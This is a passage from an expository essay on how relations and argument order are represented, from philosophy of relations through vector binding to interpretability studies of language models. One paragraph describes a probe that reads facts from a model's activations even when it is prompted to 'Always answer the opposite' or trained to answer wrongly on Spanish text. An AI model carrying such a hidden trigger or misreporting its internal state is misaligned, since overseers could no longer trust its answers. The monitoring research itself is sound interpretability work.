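The philosopher Fraser MacBride raises two objections. The first is that substitution is itself sensitive to order. If we start with Ana instructing D, substituting Ana for D gives Ana instructing herself, while substituting D for Ana gives D instructing itself. So Fine explains one relation's sensitivity to order using another relation that is also sensitive to order. The second objection is that if Antony's love for Cleopatra were the only love in the world, we could still tell it apart from Cleopatra's love for Antony, even though there would be no other case of love to compare it with. Fine and others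 have replied to both objections, and Leo's later version of the account treats substitution as a basic operation that needs no further explanation.

Donnelly asks what makes the reference fact different from its reverse. If we don't already know whether Ben instructs D2 or D2 instructs Ben, we can't use the substitution to work out who instructs whom in Ana's case. She also points out that even small children can explain the difference between Abelard's loving Eloise and Eloise's loving Abelard without comparing them to another couple. This seems the most damaging objection to the theory as an account of what such sentences mean.

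### Donnelly's relative properties

Donnelly's own theory, *relative positionalism*, replaces fixed places with properties that an entity has relative to another. Ana is an instructor relative to D, and D is instructed relative to Ana, and neither can be true without the other. D can still be an instructor relative to a sub-agent. "Is next to" involves only one such property, which both neighbours have relative to each other, so swapping them gives the same fact.

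With three participants, the properties become doubly relative. In the seating Ana–Ben–Zoe, someone who starts at Ana and goes clockwise reaches Ben before Zoe. In Donnelly's terms, relative to Ana, relative to Zoe, Ben is ahead. Starting from Ben, Zoe is ahead of Ana, and starting from Zoe, Ana is ahead of Ben. Everybody is ahead from one starting point and behind from another, so nobody has a special place. Ahead and behind swap in the mirror-image seating, so the two properties correspond to two possible seatings.

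"Between" has three doubly relative properties (front, behind and opposite) and three facts. A relation with n participants can have from one to n! such properties, depending on its symmetries. Donnelly reports an algebraic proof from an earlier paper that these properties are enough for every relation with a fixed number of participants. Such relations can have four patterns of symmetry with three participants, eleven with four and nineteen with five.

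The obvious objection to the theory is its complexity. A relation among five parties with no symmetries requires 120 properties, each nested four levels deep. The theory also treats every participant as a standpoint, even inanimate objects such as refrigerators. Donnelly replies that a standpoint in her sense involves no experience and is a parameter, like the time at which someone evaluates "it is raining".

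A more serious objection is that "Ana is an instructor relative to D" looks like a longer way of writing "Ana instructs D". Donnelly denies this and says that the property belongs to Ana alone, with D as the parameter. But then it is puzzling that Ana can't have her property unless D has the matching one. The natural explanation is that a relation between them underlies both properties, but the theory was supposed to explain that relation.

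This approach also fails for relations without a fixed number of participants. Sitting clockwise in a circle is arguably one of them, because any number of people can do it. Three people can sit in two different orders, four in six and five in 24, so each number of people needs its own set of properties.

MacBride thinks the search for a general theory is a mistake. According to him, the difference between Ana's instructing D and D's instructing Ana is basic, and we can only understand each relation separately. Donnelly started from the opposite assumption in a 2012 talk, that some difference among relations must explain why some allow several facts about the same parties and others allow only one. If MacBride is right, we understand who instructs whom by knowing what instructing is, and no general theory of order or places can replace that knowledge.

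### Telling assignments apart and naming the roles

Most of this dispute is about whether a theory distinguishes the right number of facts, which is a separate question from whether it explains what each place means. The places % and # distinguish Ana instructing D from D instructing Ana, but their labels don't show which place is the instructor's.

The gap is easy to see in the standard mathematical definition of an ordered pair, which builds order out of sets that have none:

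⟨x, y⟩ = {{x}, {x, y}}

For Ana and D, this gives {{Ana}, {Ana, D}} in one order and {{D}, {Ana, D}} in the other. The sets differ, so there is no role swap. But the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry reports Herbert Hochberg's objection that the definition presupposes the order it is supposed to explain. We have to assume that the entity with a set to itself comes first, though we could equally have decided that it comes second. A reader still has to learn that "first" means "instructor".

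Donnelly's general definition does not specify which role an entity holds either. It labels the two properties only R₁ and R₂, and swapping the labels changes nothing in the definition. The names "lover" and "beloved" are informative only because we already understand love.

Orilia tries to explain what the places mean by treating them as general roles that recur across relations, so that the doer's place in "loves" is also the doer's place in "hates". This works for many verbs, but a purchase fits his roles as awkwardly as it fits the general role lists in linguistics.

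Fine's substitutions are more useful here than they were as a theory of meaning. Suppose a reader finds instructs(Ben, D2) in a log and already knows that Ben instructed D2. If every entry follows the same convention, the reader can work out that Ana is the instructor in instructs(Ana, D). Donnelly's objection that the reference fact must be clear beforehand still applies, but the reader meets this requirement by knowing about Ben from another source. Programmers often document a function with one worked example for the same purpose.

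### Consequences for a notation

To treat instructs(Ana, D) and is_instructed_by(D, Ana) as one log entry, a designer only needs a rule for converting one form into the other. The designer doesn't have to decide whether the two forms involve one relation or two.

Positionalism's trouble with circles is no reason to avoid ordered records either. A program can store the seating as an ordered list that starts with the alphabetically first name and continues clockwise. The two seatings become (Ana, Ben, Zoe) and (Ana, Zoe, Ben), and all rotations of a seating produce the same list. The seating itself has no first place, but the rule settles who comes first in the list. Similarly, even if Fine is right that relations have no direction, a notation can still use argument order to distinguish facts.

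Such a rule has to be specific to the relation, however. If the rule for circles were applied to (principal, delegate, counterpart), it would convert (D, C, Ana), in which D has C buy a car from Ana, into (Ana, D, C), in which Ana has D buy a car from C. Ana would go from selling a car to buying one. To prevent this, the designer has to specify that a purchase has no symmetries. A reader still can't learn from that specification which place belongs to which role.

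## Binding roles to entities with vectors

Adding the vectors for Ana, D and C gives the same result no matter who buys from whom. To prevent this, vector binding multiplies each entity's vector by a vector for its role before adding them. The most general version is the *tensor product representation*. Smolensky described it in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), a year before Fodor and Pylyshyn published their critique of neural networks. He published a longer account, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, in 1990.

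The outer product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a matrix, or grid of numbers, whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. A tensor product representation is the sum of these matrices over all the bindings:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let Ana be (1, 0), D be (0, 1), the role of principal be (1, 0) and the role of delegate be (0, 1). Ana ⊗ principal then has a single 1 in the top left corner, and D ⊗ delegate has a single 1 in the bottom right. Their sum is the identity matrix, and swapping Ana and D gives a different one:

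| | Ana instructs D | D instructs Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

To find the principal, we multiply the matrix by the principal's role vector, a step called *unbinding*. The result is Ana's vector, (1, 0), when Ana instructs D, and D's vector, (0, 1), when D instructs Ana.

Unbinding works because multiplying f ⊗ r by a vector u gives f × (r · u), where the dot product r · u is the sum of the products of matching entries. With u = principal, Ana's term is multiplied by 1 and D's by 0. Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) explain in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* that role vectors can unbind their own fillers this way if they are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two have a dot product of 0.

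If the delegate's role vector is changed to (0.6, 0.8), it still has length 1, but its dot product with the principal's role vector, (1, 0), is 0.6. When Ana instructs D, the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and unbinding the principal gives (1, 0.6), which is Ana plus 0.6 of D. A system that picks the closest known entity would still answer "Ana". But if D also filled another role with the same overlap, D's weight would rise to 1.2 and the answer would be wrong.

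A better unbinding vector removes this interference. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with principal and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with delegate, so multiplying the matrix by this vector gives exactly (1, 0). Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If principal and delegate had the same vector, no unbinding vector could separate them, and the matrix would hold no more than the set {Ana, D}. Long random vectors are nearly orthonormal. With 1,000 entries, their overlap is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

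In the two-by-two example, each cell of the matrix stands for one pairing, such as Ana-as-principal. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this arrangement, using the features John-subject and Mary-object. Longer vectors spread each pairing over many cells, so a system can bind a new entity to an existing role by multiplying their vectors, without adding a feature for the pair.

### Two delegations in one sum

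Suppose Ana instructs D1 and Ben instructs D2, and a system adds up all four bindings:

Ana ⊗ principal + D1 ⊗ delegate + Ben ⊗ principal + D2 ⊗ delegate
= (Ana + Ben) ⊗ principal + (D1 + D2) ⊗ delegate

The second line would be the same if Ana had instructed D2 and Ben had instructed D1. Unbinding the principal role gives Ana + Ben, which doesn't link either of them to a delegate. This is cross-pairing, and no choice of vectors prevents it, because the two cases have the same four bindings.

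Greff and colleagues argue that a network needs representations that stay self-contained and separate when it combines them into larger structures. Nested binding can provide this for delegations. Let M₁ be the matrix for Ana and D1 alone, and M₂ the matrix for Ben and D2. The system binds each matrix to a vector for its event before adding:

T = M₁ ⊗ e₁ + M₂ ⊗ e₂

Unbinding e₁ recovers M₁, and unbinding the principal from M₁ gives Ana, not Ben. The vectors e₁ and e₂ serve the same purpose as the event tokens in an event record, and language models may use a similar mechanism, known as binding IDs. The event vectors have to be distinct, because if they overlap by 0.6, unbinding e₁ gives M₁ + 0.6 M₂, and some of the confusion returns.

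T is now a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three dimensions where a matrix has two. Schlag and Schmidhuber use a third-order tensor differently, with one dimension each for the source, the relation and the target:

Ana ⊗ instructs ⊗ D1 + Ben ⊗ instructs ⊗ D2

Unbinding Ana and then "instructs" gives D1 if Ben's vector has a dot product of 0 with Ana's, because Ben's term then disappears. The tensor preserves the pairing because both parties are in the same product. Swapping their roles also changes the tensor, but only because the source always comes first. The tensor is therefore an ordered predicate in vector form, and the writer and reader must agree on that order.

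In Smolensky's method, a person has to choose the roles and their vectors. Schlag and Schmidhuber trained a network to produce the vectors from sentences. They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short artificial stories, such as where Mary is after she went to the kitchen. The network's average error was 1.34%, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier system in their main comparison.

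Some of the network's design fits these stories better than it would fit a delegation log. Before storing a new target, the network removes the old one for the same source and relation. This works for Mary's location because she can only be in one place. But storing "Ana instructs D2" would erase "Ana instructs D1", unless the network used another of its operations to move the older fact to a different relation. The network also stores each fact in reverse under another relation, much as a log might contain both "instructs" and "is instructed by". A purchase with three parties would need another dimension or an event vector.

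In *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) show that networks can learn to bind roles to names they have never seen. They trained networks on artificial stories set in a coffee shop and asked them who filled a given role, such as the poet. Two designs with an extra memory component could answer with new names, even though nothing in the stories labelled the roles. This worked only when the training examples were varied enough, and the networks failed when the stories' structure changed too much.

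### Binding without longer vectors

A tensor product grows with each vector added. If entities, roles and events are all represented by vectors of 1,000 numbers, the product of two vectors is a matrix of a million numbers, and the product of all three is a third-order tensor of a billion. *Holographic reduced representations*, which Tony Plate developed in the early 1990s, keep the result at 1,000 numbers.

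They bind with *circular convolution*, written ⊛, which adds up the cells of the outer product in groups. Number the entries of two vectors a and b from 0 to n − 1. Entry k of a ⊛ b is the sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j equals k or k + n. For Ana = (1, 2, 0) and D = (0, 1, 3), the entries of Ana ⊛ D are:

- Entry 0: 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6
- Entry 1: 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 1
- Entry 2: 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 5

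D ⊛ Ana is also (6, 1, 5). The outer products Ana ⊗ D and D ⊗ Ana are different matrices, but the grouping depends only on i + j, so aᵢbⱼ and aⱼbᵢ go into the same sum. If a system binds Ana directly to D, swapping their roles therefore leaves the result unchanged. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) concludes from this that holographic representations can't encode order.

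A system can record which entity instructs which by binding each one to a role vector with circular convolution (⊛). Let Ana be (1, 2, 0), D be (0, 1, 3), principal be (1, 0, 0) and delegate be (0, 1, 0). When Ana instructs D, Ana ⊛ principal + D ⊛ delegate is (1, 2, 0) + (3, 0, 1) = (4, 2, 1). When D instructs Ana, D ⊛ principal + Ana ⊛ delegate is (0, 1, 3) + (0, 1, 2) = (0, 2, 5), so the two cases have different vectors. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) uses the same slot-filler format to store several features of an item in one vector.

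Another repair is to reorder the entries of one vector before binding. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) lists such fixed reorderings among the standard operations of this family of methods. If the system always swaps the first two entries in the vector of the party who receives the instruction, "Ana instructs D" becomes (1, 2, 0) ⊛ (1, 0, 3) = (7, 2, 3), and "D instructs Ana" becomes (0, 1, 3) ⊛ (2, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 7).

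Not every reordering works. Moving each entry one place to the right, and the last to the front, is the same as convolving with (0, 1, 0). Since the order of convolutions makes no difference, Ana ⊛ (shifted D) still equals D ⊛ (shifted Ana), and both are (5, 6, 1).

The objection about order is stronger for nested structures. Suppose each side of a deal has its own principal and delegate. D as the principal on the delegate's side is D ⊛ principal ⊛ delegate, and D as the delegate on the principal's side is D ⊛ delegate ⊛ principal. These are the same vector. A tensor product represents them differently because each level of nesting has its own dimension. A holographic system needs separate role vectors or a reordering for each level.

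Unbinding is also only approximate. It uses circular correlation, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* describes, and returns the filler plus noise. For unbinding to work on average, Plate recommended drawing each vector's entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, according to *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021). The noise grows with the number of bindings in the sum, which *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) identifies as a limit on the depth of nesting. Two delegations still need event vectors, as they do with tensor products.

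### DistMult and ComplEx

Some programs that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs have the same symmetry. DistMult gives every entity and relation a vector and scores a possible fact by multiplying matching entries and adding the products:

score(a, r, b) = a₁r₁b₁ + a₂r₂b₂ + … + aₙrₙbₙ

Swapping a and b doesn't change any of the products, so "Ana instructs D" and "D instructs Ana" always get the same score. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) illustrates this problem with the relation "older", since two people can't each be older than the other.

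DistMult nevertheless does well on some standard tests. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) attributes its good results on the FB15K dataset to the small number of asymmetric facts in the test data. In *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016), ComplEx, a later model that can represent direction, had an average ranking score of 0.692 on FB15K, compared with 0.654 for DistMult. The gap was wider on WN18, a dataset with many one-way relations such as "part of", where ComplEx scored 0.941 and DistMult 0.822.

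Even 0.822 is a high score for a program that can't represent direction. On WN18, DistMult ranked the right answer first in 72.8% of cases and ComplEx in 93.6%, but they put it in the top ten almost equally often (93.6% and 94.7%), probably because few of the thousands of candidates for a missing entity would produce the reverse of a true fact. A good ranking score is therefore weak evidence that a program can represent who instructs whom. Comparing its scores for the two directions would be a better test.

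ComplEx uses complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part that is a multiple of i, where i² = −1. Before multiplying, it replaces the second entity's vector with its complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The score is the real part of the sum of the products. Suppose each vector has one entry, with Ana as 1, D as i and "instructs" as i. The conjugate of i is −i, so "Ana instructs D" scores 1 × i × (−i) = 1. The conjugate of 1 is 1, so "D instructs Ana" scores i × i × 1 = −1.

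ComplEx doesn't force every relation to have a direction. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017) writes the score as four terms, two with the real part of the relation's vector and two with its imaginary part. Swapping the entities changes only the sign of the sum of the two imaginary terms. ComplEx can therefore represent a symmetric relation such as "is next to" with a real vector and "instructs" with an imaginary one, and training determines how much of each part a relation has. But the program has to conjugate the same argument each time, because conjugating the first entity instead of the second would reverse the direction of "instructs".

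### Timing and slots

Some models of human reasoning bind roles to fillers by timing. In LISA, which John Hummel and Keith Holyoak published in 1997, the units for a role and its filler fire together. For "Ana instructs D", the units for Ana and principal would fire at one moment and those for D and delegate at another. Swapping the roles would change which units fire together. Vankov and Bowers (2019), in *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization*, count DORA, a 2008 model by Leonidas Doumas, Hummel and Catherine Sandhofer, among the models that use synchronous firing. Timing keeps roles and fillers independent, so a new pairing needs no new unit. But the network has to keep the bindings apart in time, which limits how many it can hold at once, and to represent two delegations it needs another way to show which bindings belong together. Chen and colleagues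 also note that DORA's sequence of comparison and binding operations is hand-crafted.

Vankov and Bowers propose a format called VARS, which stores symbols in numbered slots and bindings in separate matrices, one for each argument position. If "instructs" is in slot 4, Ana in slot 3 and D in slot 2, the matrix for the first argument has a 1 in row 4, column 3, and the matrix for the second argument has a 1 in row 4, column 2. Swapping the roles exchanges the two columns. A second "instructs" would have its own slot and therefore its own row, which prevents cross-pairing, though not slot labelling. The format has a fixed number of slots and argument positions. In one experiment, a network had to recall who filled a role when it had never seen that filler in that role during training. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 74% when the researchers also trained it to output the sentence in VARS format.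 In a task of picking the odd one out of three objects, accuracy rose from 29% to 99%. It reached only 34% when the network had to fill the slots but not the binding matrices, so most of the gain came from the bindings.

### Tensor products inside trained networks

Nobody builds role vectors into an ordinary language model, but training could produce something equivalent. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* with a method called DISCOVER. They first choose a set of roles, such as subject, verb and object. They then train a tensor product model to imitate the network's internal vectors by finding the filler vectors, role vectors and final transformation that fit best. The transformation turns the matrix into a vector of the right length and can stretch or rotate the result. Finally, they replace the network's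 own vectors with the imitations and check whether its output is still correct.

The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each role was a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, the imitations gave entirely correct outputs at least 97.3% of the time on average for every combination of task and network design. When all letters had the same role, which reduces a list to an unordered collection, the imitations worked poorly for these networks but well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. Having more roles doesn't explain these results, because 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than 21 based on position.

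McCoy and colleagues next examined the vector that each of seven language models produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences such as "The photographer called the teacher" from this vector. When the imitation vectors used subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder reconstructed every sentence from them, including who called whom. In more varied sentences, roles based on word position fitted better than roles based on grammar. The full stop's vector may therefore encode mostly word order, and any network using it would still have to work out who did the action. The experiment also does not show whether the language models use this information, because the decoder was a separate network.

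The researchers replaced the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with imitations at all 25 layers and for every part of the input that varied between examples. The six tasks covered arithmetic, logical deduction, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. Each token's imitation vector had to encode that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". The model's average accuracy with the imitations was within 2.36% of its normal accuracy on every task.

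The imitations have an advantage because DISCOVER builds them from the correct words and roles, so they can contain information that the model's own vectors had lost. In the experiment with varied sentences, the decoder for the middle layer of GPT-OSS reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the imitations. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has a noisy version of the tensor product structure, which the imitations clean up. The imitations could also be restoring details missing from the original vectors.

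Interventions on the model's vectors are stronger evidence. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked in 98% of cases, and swapping two numbers in an arithmetic problem worked in 97.8%. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Editing a word's own vectors was usually enough to change the word, but changing a role required editing other tokens as well. Information about roles seems to be spread over more of the text than information about identity.

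The researchers also tested whether the model combines separate roles and fillers or has an independent feature for each pair, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's John-subject. They withheld some pairs when they trained DISCOVER. For example, the training data might include the letter C in other positions but never in third place. If the model had an independent feature for every pair, DISCOVER would place the fillers from n withheld pairs correctly only by chance, 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three pairs. It did substantially better than this on the larger numbers of withheld pairs in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, so the model's vectors must reuse fillers and roles to some extent.

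The results don't identify which kind of binding the networks use, because all the major vector binding methods, including holographic ones, are special cases of the transformed tensor products that DISCOVER fits. The researchers also supplied the roles by hand, and the prompts followed narrow templates. The experiments test cross-pairing only indirectly. The programming prompts contained two lists, and moving a letter from one list to the other succeeded in 95% of cases. But the roles already specified which list each letter belonged to, much as "Ana's delegate" and "Ben's delegate" would be separate roles. DISCOVER therefore started with the pairing information that a system handling several delegations has to work out itself.

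Earlier experiments found that neural networks often fail on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop reusable roles and fillers only for combinations they have met in training. If so, a model that has read many sentences about people instructing software could represent "Ana instructs D" well and still make mistakes with "D instructs Ana".

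## How language models keep track of bound entities

To tell "Ana instructs D" from "D instructs Ana", a language model has to register the order of its tokens, which attention ignores unless the designers add something to it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, set out the standard equations. When the model processes token t, it gives each token s a weight proportional to

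exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here qₜ (the *query*) and kₛ (the *key*) are the residual stream vectors of t and s multiplied by learned matrices, and d is the length of the key. The model then multiplies each token's *value*, a third kind of vector, by that token's weight and adds up the results.

None of these steps depends on a token's position. Suppose the attention weights for "instructs" in "Ana instructs D" are 0.5 on "Ana", 0.3 on "D" and 0.2 on "instructs". "D instructs Ana" has the same queries and keys, so it produces the same weights and the same sum. The same is true for "Ana" and "D". The rest of each layer handles one token at a time, so the next layer starts from the same three vectors and the argument repeats. Reordering the tokens only reorders the output vectors, a property known as *permutation equivariance*. If a program then adds or averages the outputs, both sentences give the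 same result even though their roles are swapped.

Language models usually break this symmetry with a causal mask and position codes. A *causal mask* restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. In "Ana instructs D", the vector for "instructs" can depend on "Ana" but not on "D". In "D instructs Ana" the reverse is true, so the vector differs between the two sentences. A full stop at the end can draw on all three words in either sentence, so with the mask alone, a single layer would give it the same vector in both. A second layer can distinguish the two sentences at the full stop, because it can use the vector for "instructs", which by then depends on which name came first.

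*Position codes* mark each token's place in the text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* explains that the LLaMA and Pythia models use rotary codes, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation and each position adds 60 degrees, their dot product is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens and −0.5 for tokens two places apart. Attention can therefore treat the word just before a verb differently from a word farther back.

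These additions let a model avoid the role swap, but it still has to learn which place belongs to the instructor. A rule that the instructor's name comes before the verb would work for "Ana instructs D" but fail for "Ana was instructed by D".

### Binding IDs

A prompt with two delegations adds the problem of cross-pairing. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) tested a simple version of this problem by giving LLaMA-30b short texts that placed, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asking which city Bob lives in. It proposed that the model marks each pair with a *binding ID*, an internal tag that both members share. To answer the question, the model would find the country with the same tag as Bob.

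This proposal makes two predictions. One is *factorizability*, which means that each word's activations contain everything the model uses about that word and its tag. The replacement experiment mentioned earlier confirmed this. When another country's activations replaced France's, the model placed Alice in the new country and still placed Bob in his original one.

The other prediction is *position independence*, meaning that the words' positions shouldn't matter once the tags are in place. Rotary codes enter at the attention step and aren't stored in the residual stream, so the researchers could make Alice's activations appear to come from Bob's position, and Bob's from Alice's, without changing the activations themselves. The answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries instead, the country in the later position became somewhat more likely whichever person the question named, but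 the model mostly kept the same pairs.

The most direct test exchanged the tags. If the model adds a tag to a word's vector, then

Alice's vector = "Alice" + first tag
Bob's vector = "Bob" + second tag

and subtracting the average vector for first names from the average for second names leaves roughly the difference between the tags. The researchers estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to Alice's vector and subtracted it from Bob's. They did the same with the countries. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original text:

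| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If it had lost the pairings, it would have scored about 0.5 by chance. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

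Tags that work by addition prevent cross-pairing only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If the four vectors were added together, the sum would be the same for either pairing. Event vectors in a tensor product still distinguish the pairings after addition because they multiply what they mark. Like event vectors, however, binding IDs become less reliable when they are too similar. When the researchers moved two tags close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

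Every sufficiently large model tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs. These IDs also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, IDs from the same task gave 0.88, IDs from a task about foods people like gave 0.80, and IDs from a task with long biographies gave 0.47. The method also worked for facts with three parts, such as a name, a country and a hobby. But it failed on a multiple-choice task in another model, where the token for each option seemed to store the option's letter directly.

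These experiments don't test role swaps. France can't live in Alice, so the types of the words already show who lives where. With two delegations, binding IDs would keep Ana with D1 and Ben with D2, but the ID shared by Ana and D1 wouldn't have to record which of them gives the instructions.

### Reading pairs out of a model

If the tags are real, a monitoring program could use them, rather than the model's answers, to list the facts a model has taken from a text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built such a program for Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2. Each text gave the names of two people and the country, occupation and favourite food of each. Ordinary probes identified the names and attributes, and the program then matched each attribute to the name with the most similar tag.

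To compare tags, the researchers had to find where the model's activations hold them. They moved both tags to the midpoint between them, so the model could only guess between the two countries. They then calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country would together restore the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the tags, and swapping the values in those dimensions between two names swapped the countries the model matched to them.

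On simple template sentences, the program recovered all six facts in 97% of texts. On short stories that GPT-3.5 had rewritten from the templates, the program recovered all six in 55% of texts, while asking the model questions recovered them in 93%. Most of the individual facts were still right. The average overlap between the program's list and the true list was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

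The program did much better than direct questions when something interfered with the model's answers. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, direct questions recovered all six facts in 7% of cases, while the program recovered them in 98%. They also trained a version of the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish. Its answers then had no overlap with the facts, while the program's list had an overlap of 0.68. In both cases, the model had paired people and facts largely correctly and went wrong afterwards. A developer investigating why D named the wrong principal would want to know whether the pairing or a later step had failed.

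The program can't yet do this for delegations. It infers the relation from the type of word, so a country always means "lives in". In "Ana instructs D", both fillers are parties, so their type doesn't show which one is the instructor. The similarity score is also symmetric, so it gives the same result for (Ana, D) and (D, Ana), even if the model's activations distinguish the two. With three people, it also didn't reliably separate the second person's tag from the third's. Feng and colleagues leave binding roles to fillers for future work.

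### Lookbacks

Binding IDs describe what the model stores but not how it answers a question. Prakash and colleagues traced this process through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model must then answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

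They found that the model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Answering a question then takes several steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers hold their own ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33 to 38, each drink's token also holds the IDs of its character and container. The token for "beer" now holds "first character" and "first container".
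3. The final token of the prompt receives the IDs of the character and container in the question. Attention matches them to the drink's token and retrieves the drink's own ID, such as "first drink". The final token holds this ID in layers 34 to 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that ID to fetch the word "beer".

The researchers call each retrieval a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. One serves as an address and stays next to the content that the model may need later. The other moves to the token where the question arises, and attention finds the content by matching the two copies. Because the model reads from left to right, it can't use a later question to choose which content needs an address, so it makes sense to leave many addresses in the text.

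An intervention on the final token provides the clearest evidence. The correct answer to the original story was coffee, the second drink. A second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, and its answer was tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as if the vector contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which wasn't the right answer to either story but was the first drink in the original. At those layers, the vector must have meant "the first drink".

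Ordering IDs can be consistent with position independence because the two findings concern different stages. The order of mention can determine which ID a word gets, and once the word has its ID, the model can retrieve it without checking its position again. If a program moves Bob's activations to another position, they still carry the "first character" ID.

A second version of the stories is closer to the problem of who instructs whom. It adds sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Both participants are now people, so the type of word doesn't indicate who observes whom, yet three models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seems to use another lookback here. It forms an ID for the observation sentence in layers 10 to 23, and later tokens use that ID to retrieve information about the observed character. It isn't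 clear exactly what this information is, because the stories have only two characters. The intervention also changed whether one character could see the other, rather than only swapping the observer and the observed, so it doesn't identify where the model stores who observes whom.

The evidence for each step comes from 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly. It shows how the model succeeds on this task, but it is of little help in explaining what happens when a model gets the pairs wrong.

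### Three ways to retrieve an entity

"First" and "second" are easy to keep apart, but a busy purchasing agent might have twenty delegations in its prompt. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether models still retrieve entities by their order in longer lists. They compared three mechanisms, using sentences about what people love:

- The *positional* mechanism finds the position of the pair that the question is about, such as the fourth pair, and retrieves the answer from there.
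- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked what Tim loves, it looks for the pair that contains Tim.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. An earlier step has already worked out that the answer is tea, and the pointer leads back to the word "tea" in the text.

The reflexive mechanism is useful, though it sounds circular, because the causal mask prevents a token from holding information about later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token for Tim can't hold any information about "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name token that contains "tea". A pointer formed in an earlier step can connect the question to Tim instead.

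On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so watching the model answer can't show which one it uses. The researchers therefore designed pairs of prompts that pull them apart:

| Pair | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

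They copied the final token's vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector encodes "second pair", the answer in the first prompt should be jam. If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be ale, because Ann loves ale in the first prompt. If it points to pie, the answer should be pie. If the copied vector has no effect, the model should still answer tea.

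With 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism controlled the answers at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the position that the vector indicated, so the model was still using approximate position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. The lexical mechanism had the most influence when the answer was the last entity in its group, and the reflexive mechanism had the most when it was the first. Both contributed when the answer was in between.

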